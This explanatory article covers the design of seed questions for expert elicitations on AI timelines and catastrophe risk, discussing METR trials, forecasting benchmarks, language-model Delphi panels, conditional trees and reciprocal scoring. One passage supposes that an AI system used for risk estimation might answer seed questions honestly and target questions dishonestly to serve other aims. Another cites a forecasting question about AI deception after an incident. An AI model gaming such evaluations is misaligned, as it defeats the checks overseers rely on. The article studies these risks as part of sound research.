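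Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 12% chance, and thinks 80% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened and 15% would choose it if it did not. The expected vote share is 0.12 × 0.80 + 0.88 × 0.15, or about 23%. The published figure could therefore have come from people who thought rapid progress only half as likely as readers would assume. The best answer also depends on how the institute scores it. If the penalty is the square of the error, this expert should answer 23%. If the penalty is the size of the error, the expert should answer 15%, because that vote share is much more likely than 80%.

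The difference also affects estimates of catastrophe, because the ninth round's forecasts were conditional on the scenarios. Moving ten percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress adds 0.8 points to the median expert's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100.

A co-author of the report, writing in a personal capacity, replied that asking about other panellists' judgements made it possible to reward accuracy on a question with no objective answer. That is a fair reason to ask the question, but it doesn't justify calling the results probabilities. By early December 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute had reworded the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. It made the same correction to its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

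The critic's first objection had been that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, including AI that could do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person about eight hours, and robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. Panellists could not choose a scenario with less progress, and the critic worried that the label "slow" would bias their answers towards faster progress. The report's author answered that the wording "best matching" covered slower outcomes, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

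AI progress can also exceed a scenario in one area and fall short of it in another. In the slow scenario, AI "rarely" finds new solutions to difficult problems, yet in November 2026 Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Household robots could still fall short of the same scenario in 2030. A panellist choosing between the three descriptions would then have to decide whether mathematics or household robotics mattered more, and a forecaster would have to guess how several hundred people would decide.

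### When a forecast of a benchmark is not a forecast of ability

The second dispute concerned ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems' forecasts with those that superforecasters made in 2024. In the fifth round, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human score by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. The institute's summary called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on automated forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that many of them expected an early result because they thought the test was easy to beat. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute's full report also included these reservations.

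In their explanations, the superforecasters named several weaknesses. Many questions were about weather, sport and financial data, where access to data matters more than judgement. Developers also had many attempts. If twenty systems each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

Several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Matching them is not quite the same as surpassing them, but the superforecasters' date already looks the closest of the three. As a seed question, this would reward superforecasters for understanding a benchmark's flaws. An analyst who took their high scores as a sign that they had the best view of AI's abilities would repeat the summary's mistake.

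### Wording seed questions

Ambiguous wording does more harm when experts are weighted by performance. In an ordinary survey, a panellist who misreads a question adds a little noise to one result. If it is a seed question, the misreading lowers that person's weight on everything else. In the scenario question, the expert whose belief was 12% would have lost points for reporting it. It would be better to ask for the belief without scoring it, and then ask for the probability that more than half of the panel will choose "rapid". The second question resolves yes or no, so an analyst can score it in the usual way.

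Precise wording can also exclude events that a question seems meant to cover. In the ninth round, the median expert gave an even chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this did not count because the models were already public. The ruling was correct, but someone who had foreseen the intervention would get no credit for it. Separate questions about restricting a release and restricting access would have distinguished the two.

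Definitions need the same care. In the main text of its eighth-round summary, the Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every such occupation, at no more than five times the cost, but a footnote describes it as AI that outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of such tasks. AI could meet one definition years before the other. Murphy and colleagues also had to drop a question about AI in schools from their analysis because so many people misunderstood it. A short trial, in which a few experts explain in their own words what would make the answer yes, might have caught these problems before they could affect anyone's score.

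## Unpublished experiments and measured benchmarks as seed questions

Most of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's questions take months or years to resolve. An analyst who needs weights sooner can use questions whose answers someone has measured, or is about to measure, but has not yet published. For example, experts answered Hanea and Nane's question about unvaccinated children a month before the official figures came out. AI researchers regularly run trials and tests and release the results days or months later.

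### A trial that surprised the forecasters

In early 2025 METR measured how much AI tools speed up experienced programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The developers first estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on that task. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

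Partway through the trial, METR described the design to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and asked them to forecast the result. METR did not yet know the result, so the question was a domain prediction.

| Source of the estimate | When | Effect of AI on time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | During the trial | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts | During the trial | 38% less |
| Developers | Before each task | 24% less |
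| Developers | After the trial | 20% less |
| Measured result | | 19% more |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured result is 2% to 39% more time. The forecasters who knew about machine learning did no better than the economists. Both groups' forecasts were reasonable given the published evidence, since AI had sped people up by 21% and 56% in two earlier experiments with artificial programming tasks.

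The developers had some idea of where AI would help. AI did not slow them down on the tasks for which they had forecast the largest time savings. But they misjudged the overall time savings, so an analyst who used each developer's fifteen or so tasks as separate seed questions would have counted one mistake against that developer many times.

### What the trial lacked as a seed question

METR asked the experts for a single number without quantiles, so nobody can calculate their calibration scores. It paid them for accuracy, with a maximum of $50 for most and $100 for about a third. For the first group,

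payment = $50 × (1 − error²), or nothing if this is negative

The error is the difference between the forecast and measured ratios of time without AI to time with AI. Someone who forecast 39% less time would have earned about $18, and someone who expected no effect would have earned about $49. But an expert who was certain of 39% would have earned the same as one who thought anything from 70% less to 30% more was plausible, even though only the first was overconfident.

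Experts who give ranges for a trial's result also have to allow for chance. With sixteen developers, the measured effect could easily differ from the true one by 15 percentage points. The result also depends on the method of analysis. A simple comparison of average times gives 34% more time with AI, while the headline figure of 19% comes from a regression that corrects for the AI tasks having been slightly harder. A range with a 95% quantile of 25% more time could include the result from the regression but not the one from the simple comparison, so a seed question should specify the calculation as well as the quantity.

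The trial would have been especially useful alongside benchmark questions. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated benchmark scores, but in the trial they overestimated what AI could do. In a benchmark-only set, a panellist can do well by always expecting more from AI than others do. Adding the trial would have penalised that habit, and because the error was in the opposite direction, it would probably have raised the effective number of seeds more than another benchmark could. The trial is also closer to the targets than most benchmarks. METR told the developers that it wanted to know when AI might greatly speed up AI research, and much of the disagreement about timelines is about that feedback loop.

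### Results that date within months

METR began a second trial in August 2025, using newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that AI now reduced the returning developers' time by 18% and the new recruits' by 4%, though both confidence intervals include zero.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. The trial therefore missed people and tasks that AI probably helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to record their time.

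Suppose an expert had forecast a 30% saving for the new recruits, with a 90% range from 15% to 45%. The measured saving of 4% falls outside this range, even though the expert might have been right about programmers in general. Using the result as a seed question would partly test whether experts could predict who would drop out. It would be better to wait for METR's assessment of the trial before deciding whether to score the question.

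Self-reports are a poor substitute for a trial. In a May survey, METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI had changed the value of their work. They estimated in retrospect that AI had multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025, when the first trial was under way and AI was slowing its participants down. The survey asked different people about value instead of time, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. But the developers in the trial believed afterwards that AI had saved them time, even though it had slowed them down, so analysts shouldn't score experts against such answers.

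Trials are also too rare to fill a seed set. These two each took about half a year from the first tasks to publication, and the result of the second is doubtful. Most of the remaining questions would have to come from tests of AI systems, which are quicker to run.

### Asking for a date that has already passed

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of AI-enabled biological risk, specialists estimated when AI would match a top team of virologists on a written test. Most did not expect this before 2030, but by the time the institute published the study, tests had shown that an existing model could already do it.

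This shows how far specialists' knowledge of AI can lag behind the systems, but the question would have made a poor seed. Asking when something will happen implies that it hasn't happened yet, so few people would put even their 5% quantile in the past. The true value would then fall in nearly everyone's lowest bin, and the analyst would learn that the group had underestimated the pace of progress but not which members were more accurate. If the analyst instead asked what score the best current model had just achieved, experts who suspected that AI was already close could say so, and the answers would spread out more.

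The mathematics project First Proof (2026) shows that such a score may stay unknown only briefly. Five AI systems worked on ten unpublished research problems between 2 and 5 October 2026. Thirty reviewers graded the solutions on 8 and 9 October, and the project released the results on 14 October. An analyst could have sent out questions on 6 October and scored the answers eight days later.

ProofCouncil, a system built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the ten problems, and Astra on its own solved seven. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, solved none. Epoch AI had estimated in May that such models were roughly four months behind the leading ones, so an expert relying on that estimate would probably have expected Kimi K3 to solve a few. Running Astra cost $36, down from $117 in the previous round. A panel could have forecast all four numbers, although the first two are closely related.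 First Proof plans another round for the first half of January 2027, which gives an analyst time to prepare.

### Testing panels of language models on cyber benchmarks

Cybersecurity researchers need estimates that no test can supply directly, such as how much AI raises the chance that an attack succeeds. Human experts who understand both cybercrime and AI are scarce and expensive, so Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, used language models instead. In the Delphi method, experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of one another's reasons, and then revise their answers. Lorenz and Fritz gave a language model five professional roles, such as threat analyst and malware specialist, and had another model act as the mediator.

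Lorenz and Fritz checked whether such a panel could be trusted by testing it on quantities with known answers. They used three benchmarks that measure how often various AI systems succeed at security tasks, hiding one result at a time and asking the panel to estimate it from the others. The hidden results work like seed questions, although the panel answered in a single round, without the discussion that gives the method its name.

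Estimates from the two leading models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true success rates and average errors of about 5 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other systems gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

Their ranges were much worse, containing the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as confidence intervals. The classical model would penalise a panellist who presented such ranges as 90% ranges. With twenty seeds and misses split evenly between high and low, a panellist whose ranges contained the true value 80% of the time would have a calibration score of 0.62. At 40%, the score would be about one in a million. A high correlation shows that a panel can tell strong systems from weak ones, but a risk estimate also needs well-calibrated ranges.

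The proxies tested a fairly narrow skill. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the AI systems and the benchmark, the correlation on two of the benchmarks became negative. Most of the improvement came from revealing the systems' names, so the panel was mainly using its knowledge of which AI models are better, and that knowledge is of little help in predicting how a criminal would use one of them.

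Lorenz and Fritz therefore also compared the panels with human experts on questions that have no known answer. In one study, two human panels had estimated the chance that someone would succeed in developing malware with help from AI of varying ability. The human panels differed from each other by 16.6 percentage points on average, while GPT-5.1's panel differed from one of them by only 5. This is weak evidence that GPT-5.1's panel was accurate, because the human panels disagreed with each other.

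They also repeated the 2018 ice-sheet elicitation with language models, weighting the answers equally. Under strong warming, the models' median estimate of sea-level rise from the ice sheets by 2050 was about 65 mm, compared with 120 mm for the human experts. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. The models had agreed closely on the cyber benchmarks, so success on the proxies did not guarantee agreement on forecasts centuries ahead.

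One advantage of such a panel is that an analyst can correct a misunderstanding and start again. On a question about ransom payments, four of the five members of each panel misread what the estimate was conditional on. Lorenz and Fritz found the error in the members' written reasoning, clarified the wording and reran the question. After a similar mistake about ice discharge in 2018, the human study's analysts had to adjust an expert's figures themselves.

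However, five roles played by one model are not five independent experts. In another of the cyber studies, changing the role moved the first estimates by an average of 2.4 percentage points, while changing the model moved them by 4.8. After the mediator's feedback, changing the role moved estimates by 0.5 points and changing the model by 4.4. A panel therefore needs several different models and a way to weight them.

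### Weighting the models by their scores

In July, Zheng and Zhang (2026) used language models as the experts in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*. The models answered multiple-choice exam questions by giving a probability for each option. Zheng and Zhang used a fifth of the questions in each subject as seeds and tested the models' combined answers on the rest.

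They call the method "Cooke-style", but it does not use Cooke's calibration or information scores. A model's weight depends on the average logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the correct answers. With their standard setting this amounts to

weight ∝ geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct answers

A model that typically assigned 80% probability to the correct answer therefore gets twice the weight of one that assigned it 40%. These weights are far less extreme than the classical model's.

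The table shows the percentage of questions that each combination answered correctly on the harder of the two exams.

| Panel | Equal weights | Cooke-style weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three similar leading models | 86.0 | 88.0 | 87.8 |
| Seven models of mixed quality | 83.8 | 87.8 | 88.0 |

Weighting helped more when the models differed more in quality. But in the mixed panel, the weighted combination was no more accurate than the best model alone. Its main benefit was fewer confident mistakes, which it made on 1.8% of questions compared with 3.3% for the best model.

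This is an easy test of performance weighting, because the seeds and targets came from the same exam and had the same format. The exams are public, so the models' training data may have included some of the questions. The results support performance weighting for a mixed group of models on familiar material, but they don't show that models that do well on exam questions are better at judging catastrophic risk.

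*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, describes calibration against ground truth as "a key unresolved challenge" for AI risk modelling generally. Language models can give coherent and plausible estimates of cyber risk, but nobody has shown that the estimates are accurate, and human panels disagree too much to settle the question. The AI catastrophes that concern risk modellers have not occurred, so their models can't be checked against past events as flood models can. Jackson and colleagues also point out that using AI to estimate the risks of AI is circular. A capable system might recognise the purpose of the questions and give answers that served some other aim. Seed questions don't protect against this, because such a system could answer the seeds honestly and the targets dishonestly.

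### AI that can answer the seeds

On short-range questions, AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that one system has also ranked above the median superforecaster on ForecastBench questions taken from prediction platforms. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some systems may be copying market prices. If so, they would do worse on questions about unpublished trials, which usually have no market.

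An AI system can answer far more seed questions than a human panel can. In a Metaculus tournament in spring 2026, AI systems forecast 297 scored questions and the professional team forecast 99. Analysts also have a large supply of seed questions for language models, because a model without internet access can be asked to predict any result published after its training data ends, even one that every human expert has read about.

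If AI systems answer more seeds than the people on the same panel, their calibration scores aren't directly comparable. Suppose two panellists' 90% ranges each contain the truth 85% of the time, with the misses split evenly above and below. A human who answers 40 seeds gets a calibration score of 0.81, while an AI system that answers 400 gets 0.02. They are equally well calibrated, but the AI system would lose nearly all its weight because the longer test is more sensitive to small errors in calibration. The analyst should compare them on the same questions, or lower the power of the AI system's test to one-tenth, which brings its score back to 0.81.

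The other consequence is that domain predictions no longer work so well without supervision, because a remote expert can give the question to an AI system and copy its answer. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general chatbots are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems, so an ordinary subscription may soon be enough to do this. Experts may also use AI without intending to cheat. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis.

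Suppose an overconfident expert would have a calibration score of 0.0018 unaided, but copies well-calibrated ranges from an AI system and scores 0.83. If the information scores are similar, the expert's weight before normalization rises more than 400-fold. If the expert then answers the question about catastrophe from personal conviction, that answer gets a weight based on the AI system's calibration. If every expert copies from the same system, their scores will be nearly equal and the seed questions will no longer distinguish between them.

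Supervised sessions, in person or by video, would largely prevent this, but they would cost more and make recruitment harder. Analysts could instead show every expert the same AI forecast, let them change it, and score how much each expert's changes improved it. This would measure what the expert knows that the AI system does not, which is arguably the better reason to consult a person. Experts would also have to start from an AI forecast when answering the target questions, or the seed questions would test a different skill.

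It is not clear how much AI systems would help with seed questions about unpublished experiments. Alexander says that researchers still need to learn how the systems' success declines on less traditional kinds of question. A system that relied on the studies available in early 2025 might have made the same mistake as the economists about METR's trial.

### Experts who already know the answer

The best-informed experts may also have seen the results before publication. Becker and colleagues thank more than twenty people, including Eli Lifland, for comments on the design and drafts of their paper. Lifland's forecasts for the AI Futures Project would make him an obvious choice for a panel on AI timelines. A question about the trial would test only memory in anyone who had read a draft containing the result.

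Knowing about earlier results can also give someone an advantage. In METR's survey of how AI affects the value of people's work, METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects they had in mind its earlier findings about the gap between perceived and actual gains. This is relevant expertise that an analyst should not penalise, but it differs from having seen the answer to the question.

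The analyst can ask panellists to declare which results they have seen, and then leave those questions out of their scores. This works only if enough other questions remain to compare them with everyone else. Employees of AI companies are a harder case, because they may know unpublished scores for their own company's models and be forbidden to say so. Questions about trials by outside groups would avoid most of this problem, as long as the company had not seen the results in advance.

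## Choosing near-term questions that bear on long-run risk

An analyst can score a question about an unpublished experiment within days, but the answer may have no bearing on whether AI will cause a catastrophe. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) illustrates the problem with two invented sets of forecasts. Each pairs a question that will have a clear answer by 2030 with the question of whether the world economy will be growing by more than 15% a year by 2045. In the first, the chance of such growth is 45% if AI does well on a software-engineering benchmark by 2030, and 10% if it does not. In the second, the chance is 15% whether or not the Boston Red Sox win the 2030 World Series, so the result does not help forecast growth.

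### Asking experts what would change their minds

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, describe a way to find near-term questions that bear on a long-run outcome. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Every interviewee first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as the world's population falling below 5,000. The interviewees then listed events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, often 2030, and that would raise this probability a lot. They picked the best event and gave a new probability of extinction, assuming that event had happened.

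The interviewers repeated these steps for two later dates to produce a conditional tree. The tree closely resembles the event trees from Montserrat and traces one path of increasingly strong warning signs.

Few of the events were precise enough to score, so the team rewrote them as 75 forecasting questions. One expert had imagined AI systems locking many people out of some important part of public life. The team turned this into a question about whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will have done at least one of several measurable things, such as cutting 1% of the population off from their money for a year or keeping 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election.

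Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and the team used their answers to help choose a shorter list. The same eight then spent about twenty minutes on each remaining question. They estimated the chance that the answer would be yes, and the chance of extinction by 2100 if it was. Eleven experts did the same for a few questions each.

### How much an answer is worth

McCaslin and colleagues rank the questions by their value of information, which measures how far a person expects the answer to move their forecast. If U is extinction and c is a yes to the near-term question,

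value of information = P(c) × KL(P(U|c) ‖ P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c) ‖ P(U))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure of distance that Cooke uses in the calibration score. For a new probability q and an old probability p,

KL(q ‖ p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Suppose an expert gives extinction a 5% chance and some alarming event by 2030 a 20% chance. If the event happened, the expert would raise the extinction forecast to 15%. If it didn't, the forecast would have to fall to 2.5%, because 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 5%. The divergence from the original forecast is about 0.070 if the event happens and 0.008 if it doesn't, so the value of information is 0.2 × 0.070 + 0.8 × 0.008, or about 0.020.

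That number means little by itself, so McCaslin and colleagues divide it by the maximum possible value, which is the value of learning whether extinction happens. For a 5% forecast, the maximum is about 0.199, and the question is worth about 10% of that, so the expert expects the answer to remove about a tenth of their uncertainty about extinction.

A question about a more dramatic event can be worth less. If the expert would raise their estimate of long-run risk from 5% to 50% after some disaster but gives that disaster only a 0.5% chance, the question is worth about 2% of the maximum, because the answer will almost certainly be no and a no would barely change the estimate.

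### What eight forecasters can show

McCaslin and colleagues compared the questions from the interviews with the AI questions that had attracted the most users on two forecasting websites. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative (p = .025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but the evidence for this difference was weaker (p = .10).

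The eight superforecasters supplied the ratings behind these figures, but only seven of them answered the survey that covered most of the website questions. The question about AI systems locking people out was the most informative of those for 2030, at 3.6% of the maximum, largely because of one superforecaster's answer. That person gave the event a 0.5% chance and would have raised their extinction forecast from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, which scores 25% of the maximum. The other seven averaged about 0.5% of the maximum. Leaving out that one person's answer would reduce the ratio from nine to about six.

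The comparison also favoured the interview questions, because most of them had passed a screening that relied partly on the same people's quick forecasts, whereas the website questions only had to be popular. But the screening was not very reliable, since the question that eventually scored highest, about AI killing more than a million people without an effective response, had failed it.

The eight superforecasters were also all sceptics, with an average extinction forecast of 0.25%, compared with 17% for the experts. The experts expected to learn most from whether a capable and well-aligned AI system would exist by 2070, a question worth 15% of the maximum to them and 0.4% to the superforecasters. One of the popular website questions, on whether machines would match human intelligence by 2040, came third in the experts' ranking and near the bottom of the superforecasters'.

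So the study suggests that asking experts what would change their minds can produce more informative questions than choosing popular ones, at least in the opinion of a few sceptical forecasters. It does not show which individual question is best, because none of the differences between single questions was statistically significant.

No one has checked whether forecasters change their minds as they say they will. Between July 2023 and spring 2024, the superforecasters' average extinction forecast rose from 0.25% to 0.94%, mainly because two of them roughly quadrupled theirs. Only two of the questions had answers that the group expected, on average, to change its forecast by more than this, and none of the questions had resolved yet. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking participants again once the answers to the 2030 questions are known. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has opened the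 extinction question and four of the best indicators to public forecasting.

The experts expected near-term questions to tell them little about extinction. On average, they valued the 2030 questions at 0.6% of the maximum and the later ones, mostly for 2050 or 2070, at 5.9%. If the information in all seven 2030 questions they rated simply added up, the answers would remove about 4% of their uncertainty.

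### Changing a forecast and choosing a forecaster

A question has a high value of information if its answer would change what an expert believes about the target, whereas a seed question is meant to show whose beliefs deserve more weight. The table shows invented answers to two questions from the expert above and a sceptic who gives extinction a 0.5% chance.

| | Alarming event by 2030 | High benchmark score next year |
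|---|---|---|
| Worried expert's chance of a yes | 20% | 80% |
| Sceptic's chance of a yes | 20% | 20% |
| Worried expert's extinction forecast after a yes or a no | 15% or 2.5% | 5% or 5% |
| Sceptic's extinction forecast after a yes or a no | 1.5% or 0.25% | 0.5% or 0.5% |

The alarming event is highly informative, because both experts would triple their extinction forecasts if it happened and halve them if it did not. But it is useless as a seed question, because both gave it a 20% chance and so get the same score whatever happens. Either way, the worried expert's extinction forecast is still ten times the sceptic's.

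The benchmark question has no value of information for either expert, since the answer would not change their extinction forecasts. But it discriminates well between them, because a yes is four times as likely under the worried expert's forecast as under the other's. A client who trusts both equally would start with their average extinction forecast, 2.75%. A yes would shift the weights to 80% and 20% in favour of the worried expert and raise the client's forecast to 4.1%, while a no would lower it to 1.4%. This update is legitimate only if skill at forecasting benchmarks carries over to forecasting extinction, and in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with views about long-range risk.

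Some questions may both test forecasters' accuracy and inform their views of long-run risk. One from the interviews asks whether, after a costly incident by 2030, developers or other experts will conclude that a leading company's AI system behaved deceptively. The experts gave this a 66% chance on average and the superforecasters 32%, so either answer would favour one group by about 2 to 1. Both groups also rated it among their four most informative questions for 2030. An analyst choosing seed questions for an AI panel could look for similar ones by asking each person how likely a yes is and how much they expect the answer to change their mind.

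McCaslin and colleagues also calculate a question's "value of discrimination", which is how much its answer should reduce the disagreement between two people. This helps in planning a debate, but two people can come closer to agreeing without either making a better forecast.

### Scoring forecasts against another panel

Reciprocal scoring avoids near-term questions. The organiser divides forecasters with strong records into two teams and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. The organiser can then score a forecast for 2100 as soon as the other team has answered.

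The method relies on each forecaster expecting the others to try to get the answer right, so that their best guess of the others' forecasts is their own best guess of the truth. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reciprocal Scoring* how this could fail. In their example, three people must estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and each wins a prize only if all three give the same answer. They could all write zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the careful work, and expects careful work to lead to the same answer, the other two can win only by doing it as well.

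Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One group could win a prize for accuracy, a second could win one for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third had no incentive to be accurate. The first two groups' best guesses were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third group's.

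The experiment provides less evidence about calibration. Participants also gave 5%, 25%, 75% and 95% quantiles, but the researchers scored each quantile by its squared distance from the true value. A participant could get the best score by giving the same number for every quantile, so this measure does not reward ranges of the right width.

Reciprocal scoring rewards agreement, and a panel can agree on something false. In their 2022 proposal, Karger and colleagues concede that convergence "may reflect shared misconceptions". They propose rules to discourage lazy or dishonest agreement, including using forecasters with proven records. They would also pair objective questions with reciprocal ones, and trust the reciprocal scores only if these helped to reduce noise and bias or to predict real outcomes.

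Reciprocal scoring works well against laziness and collusion but less well against shared error. In August 2020, Karger and colleagues had two teams of successful forecasters use it to estimate deaths from COVID-19 in the United States. The teams ranked thirteen policies in much the same order. But their combined median for deaths in 2021 was about 110,000, and actual deaths had reached 317,000 by the end of September. Forecasters paid for accuracy might have made the same mistake, but it would eventually have shown up in their scores. Seven of the nineteen participants who answered a survey afterwards said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

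For AI extinction, the choice of panel could determine the result. If an expert who believes the risk is 17% has to predict the median of a panel like McCaslin's eight superforecasters, they should answer well below 1%. A high score would show that the expert understood the sceptics, not that the sceptics were right. If an analyst used such scores as performance weights, and experts gave their predictions of the panel's median as their own forecasts, most of the weight would go to those nearest that median. The weighted forecast would then mostly repeat the panel's view.

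### Replaying a game to test conditional forecasts

Conditional trees depend on forecasts of how high the risk will be if a given event happens, and these are easy to misread. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study was surprised that experts thought extinction more than twice as likely with a warning shot as without one, since a frightening incident might push governments to act and so reduce the risk. The incident could reduce the risk and still go with a higher forecast, because it would also be evidence that AI was more dangerous.

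McCaslin and colleagues deliberately allowed both causal and non-causal links, because a question is worth asking if its answer is good evidence about long-run risk. But a government choosing a policy needs to know which links are causal. In Alexander's example, the economy may be more likely to do badly after the Democrats win an election, but only because voters chose them during a slump that had already begun. Similarly, forecasters might expect more danger in a world that pauses AI development, because only alarming events would persuade governments to pause.

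Nobody can check a causal forecast about the real world directly, since history happens only once. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a free strategy game in which several civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) show forecasters a report on the state of a game at turn 60 and ask about later turns, up to turn 270. To test a causal forecast, they copy the saved game, change one thing and let the game continue. In the first trials, they switched a civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold.

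Nine AI models all forecast the altered games better when told about the change. But in a separate test, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on ordinary forecasts, 0.165 when the question included a condition that changed nothing, and 0.360 when it described the switch to a republic, which is worse than answering 50% every time. The "if" wording did not worsen the score, so the model seems to have had trouble working out what a republic would change. Alexander reports that about a year earlier the institute had also found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The institute expects results from a larger test within months.

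The game can also help test whether forecasters who do well on short-range questions also do well on long-range ones. Lee and colleagues compared the scores of 30 models in the game with their scores on real-world questions. The correlation was 0.63 for game forecasts 30 turns ahead, fell to 0.17 at 150 turns, and rose again to 0.48 at 210. Calibration was also worse at long range. In a related analysis, about half of the civilisations' treasuries ended up below the 10% quantile in forecasts 180 or more turns ahead. An analyst who weighted forecasters by their results at turn 90 could find out the same day whether the weights improved the forecasts for turn 270.

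So far, these results are mostly about AI models. In a pilot with ten people, the group's average forecast was no better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. Alexander argues that although the real world is harder to forecast than a game, the gap between ordinary and causal forecasts may be similar in both. A similar gap is less likely for AI risk, because experts disagree about what rules govern an AI catastrophe. Freeciv's rules are fixed, and a forecaster can learn from them what a republic does.

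## An example set of seed questions for an AI elicitation

The 24 illustrative seed questions below combine methods from the elicitations and trials already described, but nobody has used them as a set. The imagined panel meets in January 2027 to estimate the year in which AI will be able to do all white-collar work and the probability that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100. Experts give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for every seed question. Twenty-four is well above the 15 that Hanea and Nane recommend as a minimum, so the analyst can discard a few that prove unusable.

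### Five families of questions

Three seeds concern trials that researchers have finished but not published. Jackson and colleagues suggest using "uplift" studies, which measure how much an AI model helps people such as novice hackers, to check parts of a risk model. The modellers would compare the trial's result with their own estimate before adding it to the model. The same results can test experts. For an invented trial, the question might be:

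> Researchers gave 120 people with no security training the same hacking exercise. A coin toss decided who could use a leading AI model and who could use only a search engine. How many percentage points higher was the AI group's completion rate? (Use a negative number if it was lower.)

The answer is the difference between the raw completion rates, with dropouts counted as failures. The researchers deposit this answer with a third party before the panel responds. The analyst discards the question if more than a fifth of the participants dropped out.

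Four seeds ask about benchmark scores that a testing organisation has measured and withheld:

> In December 2026 a testing organisation ran six leading public models on 200 mathematics problems that it has never published. What percentage did the best model solve?

The score must come from the organisation's own run, with one attempt per problem, the same instructions for every model, and publicly available versions of the models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* supports these rules, noting that developers frequently report scores obtained with non-standard prompts and that outside testers often get much lower ones. Meta once submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick to a public leaderboard, and it differed substantially from the version Meta released. The problems also have to be hard enough. On the exam benchmark MMLU, GPT-3 scored about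 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Many leading models then clustered in the high 80s, so a question about the next MMLU score would barely test anyone's view of AI progress.

Six seeds are predictions with answers due in three to twelve months. Three of them cover the computing power behind the largest known training run, the leading AI companies' revenue, and the share of work that people do with AI. The others cover the number of AI bills introduced in US state legislatures, the share of Americans who tell a named pollster that AI development should slow down, and losses from cybercrime:

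> The FBI put reported losses from cyber-enabled crime at $10.3 billion for 2022 and nearly $21 billion for 2025. What total will it report for 2026?

The answer is the total first published in the FBI's annual report, ignoring later revisions. The question is void if no report appears by the end of 2027. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median forecast for this figure of $25 billion if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The result could therefore be evidence for slow or rapid progress, but only weak evidence, because losses also depend on ordinary fraud and on how many victims report it.

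The question about law uses the number of bills introduced because only one or two major AI laws may pass in a year, and quantiles work badly for small counts. Hanea and Nane give the example of an expert who expects one of ten coral reefs to become diseased. The only lower whole number is zero, but using zero as the 5% quantile implies a 5% chance that a negative number of reefs will be diseased.

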